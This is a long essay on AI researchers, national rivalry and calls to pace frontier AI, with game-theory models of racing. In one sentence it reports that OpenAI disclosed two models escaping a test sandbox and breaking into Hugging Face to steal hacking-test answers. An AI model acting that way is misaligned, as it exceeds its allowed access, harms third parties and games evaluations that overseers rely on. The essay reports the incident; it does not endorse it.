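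In the spring of 2026, two Chinese scientists joined Senator Bernie Sanders for a panel at the US Capitol, where Sanders called for international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of a lobby group funded by Meta said he was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Chinese scientists, like the Soviet delegates to Pugwash, do risk more than Americans when they contradict their government, so it is reasonable to treat their public statements with care. But Americans who dismiss such scientists as propagandists before hearing them lose one of the few ways to check their own picture of China.

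### Which parts hold

Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and in late 2026 they are less than a year behind. This rivalry is therefore more real than the race with Germany for the atomic bomb, and outsiders can check it far more easily because they can download the rival's models and test them. There is very little evidence for the more alarming claim that the Chinese state is running a crash programme to reach AGI before the United States. That claim would become much more credible if Beijing concentrated the country's computing power in one project, or if the best Chinese laboratories all stopped publishing their models.

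Bessent's conclusion depends most on his least supported belief, that whoever falls behind loses everything. Nobody has shown that a lead of a few months in AI would bring lasting dominance, and most advances so far have spread quickly. Self-improving AI might change that, but the leading country would then also be the first to find out whether it could control such a system, and would have had the least time to prepare.

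## What have AI researchers done when asked to serve a national cause?

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google took on part of the work. The following spring several thousand Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract because Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but said it would keep helping the armed forces in other areas.

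Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, just as MIT's missile guidance laboratory had continued after the university gave it up. But the protesting employees did get Google to rule out weapons work for more than six years, until it dropped the ban from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika justified the change in a blog post by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

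AI researchers surveyed around 2020 mostly objected to some kinds of military work but not to all of it. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, but few objected to software for military logistics. A smaller survey by CSET, published in 2020, found that most American AI professionals felt positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the full-scale war in Ukraine, and many people at today's frontier companies had not yet entered the field. The documents researchers signed in 2026 are a better guide to their current views, at least for those who signed.

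### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use the companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February to agree. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of its products, or to compel it to cooperate under a Korean War-era law on defence production. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop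 using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

Amodei was willing to serve his country, and he opened his statement of 26 February by affirming the importance of using AI to defend the United States and defeat its autocratic adversaries. He supported using Claude for foreign intelligence, so his first refusal did little for people outside the country. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it. A reliable enough model could therefore remove that objection. By contrast, the physicists who pledged in 1985 to take no missile-defence money refused a whole programme.

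During the dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. Within days, the number of signers grew from a few hundred to around 900, most of them at Google. They had seen that such refusals usually fail because a government can easily replace one supplier. But only a handful of companies could provide models this capable, so a joint refusal would have been hard to get around.

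OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the same two limits. But OpenAI had accepted the wording about lawful purposes and relied partly on existing law and its own technical safeguards. Critics thought this much weaker than an outright ban. After complaints, OpenAI added explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded the company had rushed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in early March. She said that AI had an important role in national security, but that the company should have deliberated longer about surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation.

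Anthropic sued, and more than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in its support. They defended Anthropic's refusal partly by appealing to the national interest, arguing that punishing a leading American AI company would make the United States less competitive. A federal judge in California suspended the government's measures in late March, but an appeals court in Washington let a related order stand in April.

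### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group of employees made a different kind of appeal on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a hacking test. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They thought society might need to buy time, but said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the tools for pacing AI progress.

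The signers wanted a third party to be able to verify any future slowdown and hold every company to the same rules, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved on the first day, counts 1,134 signers. The last column of the table comes from the researcher Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes. He compared a slightly later count with the number of people who gave each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

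| Employer | First-day signers | Share of all signers | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – |

Trask's percentages are rough. His staff figure for Google appears to cover only Google DeepMind, although some signers work elsewhere in the company. The totals also include recruiters and salespeople, who are less likely to have a view on automated research. Still, about 96 per cent of the staff he counted had not signed by the end of the first day. But the signers were unusually senior, including Amodei, four of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

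The Google employees of 2018 protested against their own management, whereas in July 2026 managers signed too, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic therefore risked less by signing than the Maven protesters had, though 267 people still withheld their names.

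The companies' support is also a reason for some suspicion. A company that wants to slow down gains if the government makes its competitors slow down too, and established companies can often bear rules more easily than newcomers. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "a bit conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. But most signers gave reasons that would be odd from people seeking a commercial advantage. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of that work every month and that he did not know where this would stop.

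Many signers evidently thought hard about the text. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but wanted a plan in place before a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. His colleague Luke Drago feared that a badly designed scheme would concentrate control of AI.

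Nate Soares, who leads an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. The engineers, he added, would not begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve commutes. He is right that the statement plays down how frightened some of its signers are. But people like Sawyer would not have signed a blunter one, and the statement was valuable partly because so many senior people at competing companies agreed to it.

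### How the signers wrote about China

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for a way for everyone to hold back together.

The signers did not mention China in the statement. Of the 70 who left public comments, three named it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once "all of us in China & the US" could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Michael Thiessen, also at Google, noted that China had indicated it wanted to collaborate on safety. Only Alex Zhao of OpenAI described China as a rival, but he mainly feared the race itself. He recalled that Manhattan Project scientists had worried about setting fire to the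 atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway, and he expected governments racing over AI to take similar risks.

Six more commenters mentioned competition between countries without naming China, and five of them treated it as a danger to everyone. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for example, feared a race to the bottom in which "no nation will win". The sixth, Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, was the only one of the 70 to say that the United States should keep its edge. He also opposed slowing down while competitors kept advancing. In all, nine of the 70 brought up China or national rivalry.

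Christian Ryan of Anthropic is harder to classify. He wrote "as a foreign national" that an effort with American support was existential for "the liberties of the free world". This resembles Amodei's view that democracies should lead, but Ryan did not mention a rival.

These comments show how a self-selected group chose to argue in public. An employee who thought that losing to China was the greatest danger would probably not have signed, and a signer who thought so might have kept quiet about it. The count is still informative because most signers did not use nationalist framing, even though it would have appealed to the government they were addressing.

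They nevertheless addressed only the US government. This made practical sense, because nearly all of them worked for American companies, and the US government could do the most to regulate those companies and negotiate with China. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who signed, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first, since the two could bring other countries along. One anonymous colleague wanted an effort "not tied to any individual country", which is hard to reconcile with asking the White House to support it.

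### The government's answer

The day after the statement appeared, Altman told reporters that he had already talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. On 4 August, when the statement had more than 1,300 signers, Josh Gottheimer became one of the members of Congress to back it (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*).

In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said winning would help to deal with the risks. By the next day he was calling attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and saying he was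 the only guardrail it needed, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026).

Trump's argument addresses the fear that China will get ahead, but the signers mainly feared that the companies would lose control of their own models, and an American lead does not make those models any easier to control.

David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, made a better argument. Superville and Tang report that he pointed out that the people asking for a slowdown were setting the pace themselves, and said they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Each company could slow down by itself, and Anthropic later did so to a small extent. But an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law, as Stephanie Chan of Google noted in her comment on the July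 statement, and American companies could not bind Chinese ones in any case.

Support for some restraint was broader than Trump suggested. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails, provided the United States kept its lead over China. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi Jinping's position. On 29 September the White House issued an executive order on superintelligence and announced an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

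The signers got part of what they wanted. The accord encouraged companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Evaluators could help verify a slowdown and a hotline could help build trust, but neither would slow AI development without a further agreement.

### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought the second step could give companies time for safety work without the United States losing its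 lead.

In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days, as Stan (2026) describes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Officials in Beijing might have rejected any plan from an American company, but by asking for a slowdown and chip controls together, Amodei made it easy for them to treat the slowdown as a cover for the controls. He had made a similar argument in July. The programmer Simon Willison notes that, shortly before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Amodei again warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States.

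On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). After training each model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

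Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him adding that these companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up about a ninth to a quarter of the American lead if every American company delayed and no Chinese company did. Only Anthropic delayed, so the country risked much less. Anthropic could lose ground to its American competitors, so it risked more by delaying than it would have by signing a statement.

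In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also says that his strategy, a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be responsible, does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. These positions are hard to reconcile if a rival speeds up, because a company that must stay ahead of authoritarian states would then have less time.

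Eli Lifland's central criticism in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) is that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concludes that the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

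Lifland's plan depends on his estimate of how hard the safety problem is, which Amodei does not share. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If so, the United States could slow down for much of that time without falling behind. But if the problem is as hard as Lifland thinks, a slowdown by American companies alone would end long before the safety work was done.

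### National lines through the profession

Governments have also begun to sort AI researchers by nationality, regardless of what the researchers think of the AI race. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, as written, covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Many people who build American AI are foreign citizens, so such a rule divides research teams. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which avoided having to separate colleagues by citizenship.

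The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, caused a similar dispute in March 2026. They published rules that appeared to bar submissions from institutions on many American sanctions lists, including some large Chinese companies. Chinese scientific associations objected, and the national association for science and technology said it would stop paying for scholars to attend. Within days, the organisers narrowed the rule, which had gone further than American law required, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. Unlike the Allied scientists who wanted to exclude their German colleagues after 1918 and did so for seven years, the organisers were trying to comply with the law.

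In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives into its reserve as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines. They were to advise the army part-time on technology while keeping their civilian work. The army gains expertise that it would struggle to hire at a military salary. But Palantir sells software to the army and OpenAI was seeking military work, so the arrangement also brings suppliers close to the officials who choose between them.

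### Statements with Chinese scientists

Other researchers have worked across the same borders. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Western scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio together with Chinese colleagues, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, and it should not help people build weapons of mass destruction. The signers recalled that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. At a later meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that countries could verify.

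Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Zhang also signed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This went much further than "Pacing the Frontier", which asked only for the tools to slow down. However, most of the scientists at the dialogues held university posts, so calling for a prohibition would not mean asking their own employers to give up their main product.

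The dialogues, like the Pugwash meetings, depend on people whose governments are willing to listen to them. Yao has that standing in China. Jacob Coxon, who signed the July statement while at Anthropic and later resigned over his concerns about AI, said in September that he hoped people working on the same technology in China would also decide to build it "in a measured manner". He did not claim to know whether they had. None of the first-day signers of "Pacing the Frontier" gave a Chinese company as their employer, so engineers in Beijing could learn from the list what many of their American counterparts thought, but the Americans could not use it to learn what engineers in Beijing thought.

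## Which lessons hold for AI researchers?

At least seven things could lead experts to use their knowledge for a national cause, or to keep doing so. The table gives a rough judgement of each in the four cases.

| | 1914 | Bomb project | Cold War | AI since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief in the threat | Strong on all sides | Strong until 1944–45 | Strong in both countries, with exceptions | Strong among some officials and company leaders; many researchers fear losing control of AI more |
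| Government prompting | Some, through propaganda bureaus | Little at first, since physicists approached the government | Strong | Strong in the United States, but companies also prompted the government |
| Money | Little for the signers | Little for the physicists | Strong, mainly as research funding | Strong, as investment and contracts |
| Secrecy | Press censorship | Strong | Strong | Partial |
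| Curiosity | Little sign of it among signers | Strong | Strong among weapons designers | Likely, but poorly documented |
| Fear for careers | Some | Some | Strong, especially for advisers with clearances | Some, but poorly documented |
| Contact with the other side | Mostly broken off | Almost none | Rare until 1957, then regular but supervised | Frequent, though under pressure |

In all three historical cases, most participants believed in the threat and had poor information about the other side. Money was not a necessary motive, since neither the Ninety-Three nor the refugee physicists acted for pay. Curiosity does not explain why a theologian would sign a manifesto. Contact with foreign colleagues did not guarantee good judgement. The scholars of 1914 had met foreign colleagues at congresses for years, and Friedrich Loofs kept defending the invasion of Belgium in letters to an English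 friend.

These causes are hard to separate because they tend to arrive together. Within a few weeks, a war increases the danger, brings in censorship and cuts off foreign mail. Comparing people within a single case is more useful. The American air force, which wanted bombers and missiles, forecast far more Soviet missiles than the army and navy did under similar secrecy rules, so its interests probably affected its forecasts. But the CIA, which had no bombers to fund, also forecast too many.

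Better information was not enough to make people leave. James Chadwick saw at least as much intelligence on the German bomb as Joseph Rotblat did, but only Rotblat left. Scientists at the Chicago laboratory dissented more than those at Los Alamos, though both groups worked for General Groves and had feared the same enemy, so spare time and leadership probably also influenced dissent.

Some causes can't be told apart even this way. A physicist who agrees with a policy and one who is afraid to object may both say nothing. Funders choose people who already share their views, so it is hard to know whether the money changed anyone's mind. Funding also doesn't always push people in the expected direction. Matias (2026) reviews *Strange Stability*, a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about Cold War scientists who advised the government while working privately for weapons makers. Two of them,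 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, became known for a *Scientific American* article opposing a weapon, published while they held contracts with weapons makers. By Wilson's account, their first draft had supported the weapon, and the magazine steered them toward opposing it.

Matias wonders whether some well-funded people who warn of AI catastrophe are also after money and influence. He admits his own case for paying independent evaluators is partly a financial argument. People who warn about AI and people who want to race China can both gain from being believed, so their claims deserve the same scrutiny.

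### How far AI resembles the bomb

The National Interest (2025) reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has explicitly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. It argues that China is the country applying the project's lessons to AI.

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, from about 2019, Martin and Halina objected to the comparison. They pointed out that physicists understood fission before the project began, which left a clear engineering problem, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. The project also gathered most of the leading experts in one military effort, had extraordinary funding, and was driven by fear of the Nazis.

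Some of these differences have shrunk. Martin and Halina estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money and thought AI might attract that much over several decades. American private investors now put more than nine times that amount into AI in a year. Developers also have a clearer method for improving AI. Rendall and colleagues describe how, for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved models by using more data and computing power. Other differences remain, and they affect what AI researchers can learn from the project.

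Researchers at AI companies are in two competitions, one between companies and one between countries. A leading American company's closest competitors are usually other American companies, with Chinese companies some months further back. A manager who says that work must speed up because of China may be more worried about an American rival. If so, the manager's company could slow down and lose customers without the United States losing its lead.

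AI also has many uses. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon. This range of uses makes it harder to refuse military work. A physicist who objected to bombs could study galaxies instead, but improving a general model's reasoning makes it more useful to both hospitals and armies. Holding back AI research also delays the benefits of its peaceful uses.

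Martin and Halina note that researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI, whereas everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first test that it had succeeded. *Against racing to AGI* treats a defined goal as part of what makes something a race, and remarks that there is no such thing as a "GDP race". It says the goal of AGI racing is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. Without an agreed way to recognise AGI, it is hard to show that a rival has stopped pursuing it. Samuel Goudsmit could conclude from papers in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb, but no similar find could prove that a country will never build AGI.

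Researchers today are better off in one respect, because much AI progress is visible and they can test a rival's released models themselves. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. AI advances are also relatively easy to fake, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and other countries might spend heavily trying to match an ability that does not exist. Chips are easier to monitor than software, and according to one work in Hatz's review, checking compliance with an AI treaty could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware.

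Martin and Halina also found one real similarity: the people who build a technology often have little say in how others use it. The Chicago scientists learned this in 1945. In 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use AI models for any lawful purpose, whatever their makers thought.

### Belfield's three lessons

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, an essay aimed partly at machine-learning researchers who know little history, drew three lessons from the Manhattan Project and the missile gap: researchers should make sure they are really in a race, be careful about secrecy, and not give up their power as experts too easily.

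Belfield thinks people should be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they call for a sprint or join one. He suggests checking government spending, where computing power is and how people use it, and whether top researchers have stopped publishing. AI researchers are well placed to notice when top researchers stop publishing, as Soviet physicists were during the Second World War.

One commenter accused Belfield of hindsight. The physicists did not know what Germany was doing, and the commenter thought they were right to give heavy weight to the possibility that Hitler would get nuclear weapons first, instead of waiting for proof. Belfield largely agreed. He considered the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 defensible, but found it striking that accurate information in 1944 and 1961 did not stop the build-up.

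This concession weakens his first lesson as he stated it. If physicists were right to start work because of a modest chance of a German bomb, then requiring high confidence before starting is too strict. The requirement makes more sense for continuing, because by then people have had time to find out more.

Another commenter objected that Belfield based his lessons on two cases in which experts overestimated a rival and merely mentioned cases in which they underestimated one. For example, American estimates that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb were far too long. Belfield replied that he was not claiming mistaken sprints are more common, but wanted to give people a memorable example so they would ask whether they were in Daniel Ellsberg's situation. That is reasonable, as long as they also remember Andrei Sakharov, whose country faced a real rival.

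Belfield argues that secrecy pushed doubters aside and kept both false alarms going. He also warns that access to secrets flatters people by making them feel they belong to a select group who know what is really happening. He accepts that some secrecy is justified to keep dangerous knowledge from opponents, as it probably was when Enrico Fermi withheld his graphite measurement.

It helps to separate secrets about how to build something from secrets about why it is needed. An AI company has good reason to protect its model weights from thieves. A government that asks researchers to hurry because of a threat it can't describe is asking for much more trust, and the missile gap shows that such trust can be misplaced. When a government has to protect its sources, it could let a few sceptical outsiders see the evidence, preferably people whose budgets don't depend on the conclusion.

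One objection to the third lesson was that the scientists of 1939 had used their power very effectively, but for a mistaken purpose, rather than giving it up. Belfield answered that he had two stages in mind. First, researchers should not join in calling for a sprint merely because they think it is inevitable. Later, they need not stay once they learn that there is no race and that they have no influence over the programme. He regards leaving, or threatening to leave, as a powerful way to shape outcomes.

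The historical record only partly supports the idea that researchers have bargaining power. The bomb project continued after Rotblat left. The West German physicists who refused to work on nuclear weapons in 1957 had more influence because their government could not easily replace them. Belfield says that AI researchers' opposition to autonomous weapons has "meaningfully slowed" American work on them, but the survey he cites measured researchers' opinions, not whether their opposition slowed the work. A researcher who resigns from one AI company can also join a competitor and speed up its work. Researchers therefore have the most bargaining power when several who are hard to replace act together and set their conditions before they join, which John Dewey's supporters failed to do in 1917.

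### What is it worth to find out?

When Isidor Rabi told Fermi that ten per cent was not remote, he was weighing the probability of a disaster against its size. A researcher can do the same for a race. Suppose losing to a racing rival would do your side 100 units of harm, racing would halve that harm, and haste would add 10 units, for example through accidents. These figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

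| Loss to your side | Rival races | Rival does not race |
|---|---|---|
| You race | 60 | 10 |
| You hold back | 100 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival races, the expected losses are:

racing = 10 + 50*p*

holding back = 100*p*

When *p* is 0.3, the expected loss is 25 from racing and 30 from holding back, so racing is slightly better even though the rival is probably not racing. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2. This is the best argument for the physicists of 1939, and it holds even if they were wrong about Germany.

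If you could find out what the rival was doing before you decided, then three times in ten you would learn that it was racing, race too, and lose 60. The rest of the time you would hold back and lose nothing. The expected loss would fall from 25 to 18, so checking would be worth 7. Real intelligence is less reliable. A check that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the rival was racing, would reduce the expected loss to 21.8 and be worth 3.2, which could still justify a short delay.

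The calculation so far assumes that your choice doesn't affect the rival's. If your racing raises the probability that the rival races from 0.3 to 0.6, your expected loss from racing is 10 + 50 × 0.6 = 40. The expected loss from holding back is still 30, so holding back is now better. With these numbers, racing is better only if the probability that the rival races stays below 0.4 when you race.

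Checking also becomes more valuable. In this version, there is a 0.3 chance that the rival will race whatever you do, a 0.3 chance that it will race only if you do, and a 0.4 chance that it will not race at all. Racing is the better choice only against the first kind of rival. Knowing which kind you faced would cut your expected loss from 30 to 18, so the information would be worth 12 instead of 7. But you would need to know how the rival would react, which you can't learn directly from satellite pictures and published models.

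*Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons to expect such a reaction. Racing may convince the rival that it must race to avoid being dominated, and that mutual restraint is impossible. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain its opponent will race regardless, because it considers such certainty unrealistic. In the example above, a country with that certainty should race, since 60 is less than 100.

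That answer depends on how much harm haste does. If the rival's probability of racing stays at 0.3, racing stops being worthwhile once the harm exceeds 15. If the harm exceeds 50, racing is the worse choice even against a rival that is certain to race. Much of the argument about AI is about the size of this harm. Pete Hegseth, who thinks moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, must believe it is small, while Eli Lifland, who thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, must believe it is very large. They could still disagree about whether to race even if they agreed completely about China.

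### When more information makes a race more dangerous

The calculation makes information look purely beneficial. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, reached a different result with a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down:

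score = capability − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and μ is 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning too little to justify the risk, so both teams take full precautions and the probability of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts precautions to make up for its weakness, and the probability of disaster rises to 33 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, it rises to 42 per cent.

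In the last case, the danger comes from close races. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without letting the other team overtake it. With *e* at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.25 takes a quarter of full precautions, so the probability of disaster is 75 per cent. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can take full precautions, which makes it completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the ranking. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, it can be safer for everyone to know all the capabilities than for each team to know only its own.

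In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck by making the chance of winning depend on the difference between the scores:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and more than 99 per cent when *m* is 10. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when leads are highly decisive. Otherwise the reduction in competition outweighs the loss of precautions.

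These results do not contradict Belfield's advice, because they concern a different kind of information. In both models, everyone is competing and the only uncertainty is how capable the competitors are. Belfield wants to know whether the rival is racing at all, because if it isn't, there is no competitive reason to cut precautions.

The results are still worrying for AI, where companies regularly see from public rankings how close they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to be more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one, which describes most new AI models fairly well. On the other hand, companies publish so much that they would find it hard to avoid knowing how close their competitors are. Secrecy could also hide that a rival had slowed down.

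*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this last kind of information. It opens with a January 2026 meeting where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. In the paper's model, two firms keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop. Further advances risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop provided the other does.

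If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, neither may ever stop, which makes disaster certain. When trust is so low that each firm thinks the other is fairly likely to be a "crazy type" that will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, finding out faster can at first make matters worse, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

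A competitor can also learn more from a public warning than its author intended. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning suggests that the laboratory is further ahead than outsiders thought. A competitor that believes it can still catch up may then speed up, although confirming the danger also gives it a reason to slow down. A joint warning from staff at many companies, like the one of July 2026, reveals less about any single company.

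Researchers benefit most from knowing whether a rival is racing and whether it would stop if others did. Comparing the latest test scores helps less and may make a close race more dangerous.

### Questions to put to a race claim

A researcher who is told to hurry because of a rival can ask the following.

1. Who is racing, and towards what? "China" might mean the government, a company such as DeepSeek or a military laboratory, and the goal might be AGI, customers or better drones. A claim that is true of one may be false of another.
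2. What should we see if the rival is not racing? *Against racing to AGI* mentions modest government investment in the most advanced models, researchers who still move between countries, and leading models that anyone can download. Someone who says that a rival is racing should be able to explain such signs, or show that they have disappeared.
3. Who last checked, and who paid for the check? It is a bad sign if an organisation spends billions on keeping ahead and almost nothing on finding out whether anyone is behind it.
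4. What would coming second cost? A company might lose a year's sales and a country might lose a war, and only losses that nobody could recover from justify taking great risks to avoid them.
5. How will the rival react if we speed up? The answer should include the case in which neither side builds the technology.
6. Would I accept this argument from someone on the other side? An engineer in Beijing could quote the White House's plan for "global dominance" as proof that China must hurry.
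7. What evidence would make me stop?

The last question is the hardest to answer honestly once the work is under way, as Robert Wilson's later puzzlement about having stayed at Los Alamos suggests. It is easier to name the evidence that would justify leaving before starting the work. Someone who joins a frontier company because of China might leave if the leading Chinese laboratories accepted limits that outsiders could verify, or fell years behind. They might also leave if managers kept ignoring failed safety tests or replaced the original purpose with a new one, as happened when the bomb meant to deter Germany became a bomb for use on Japan.

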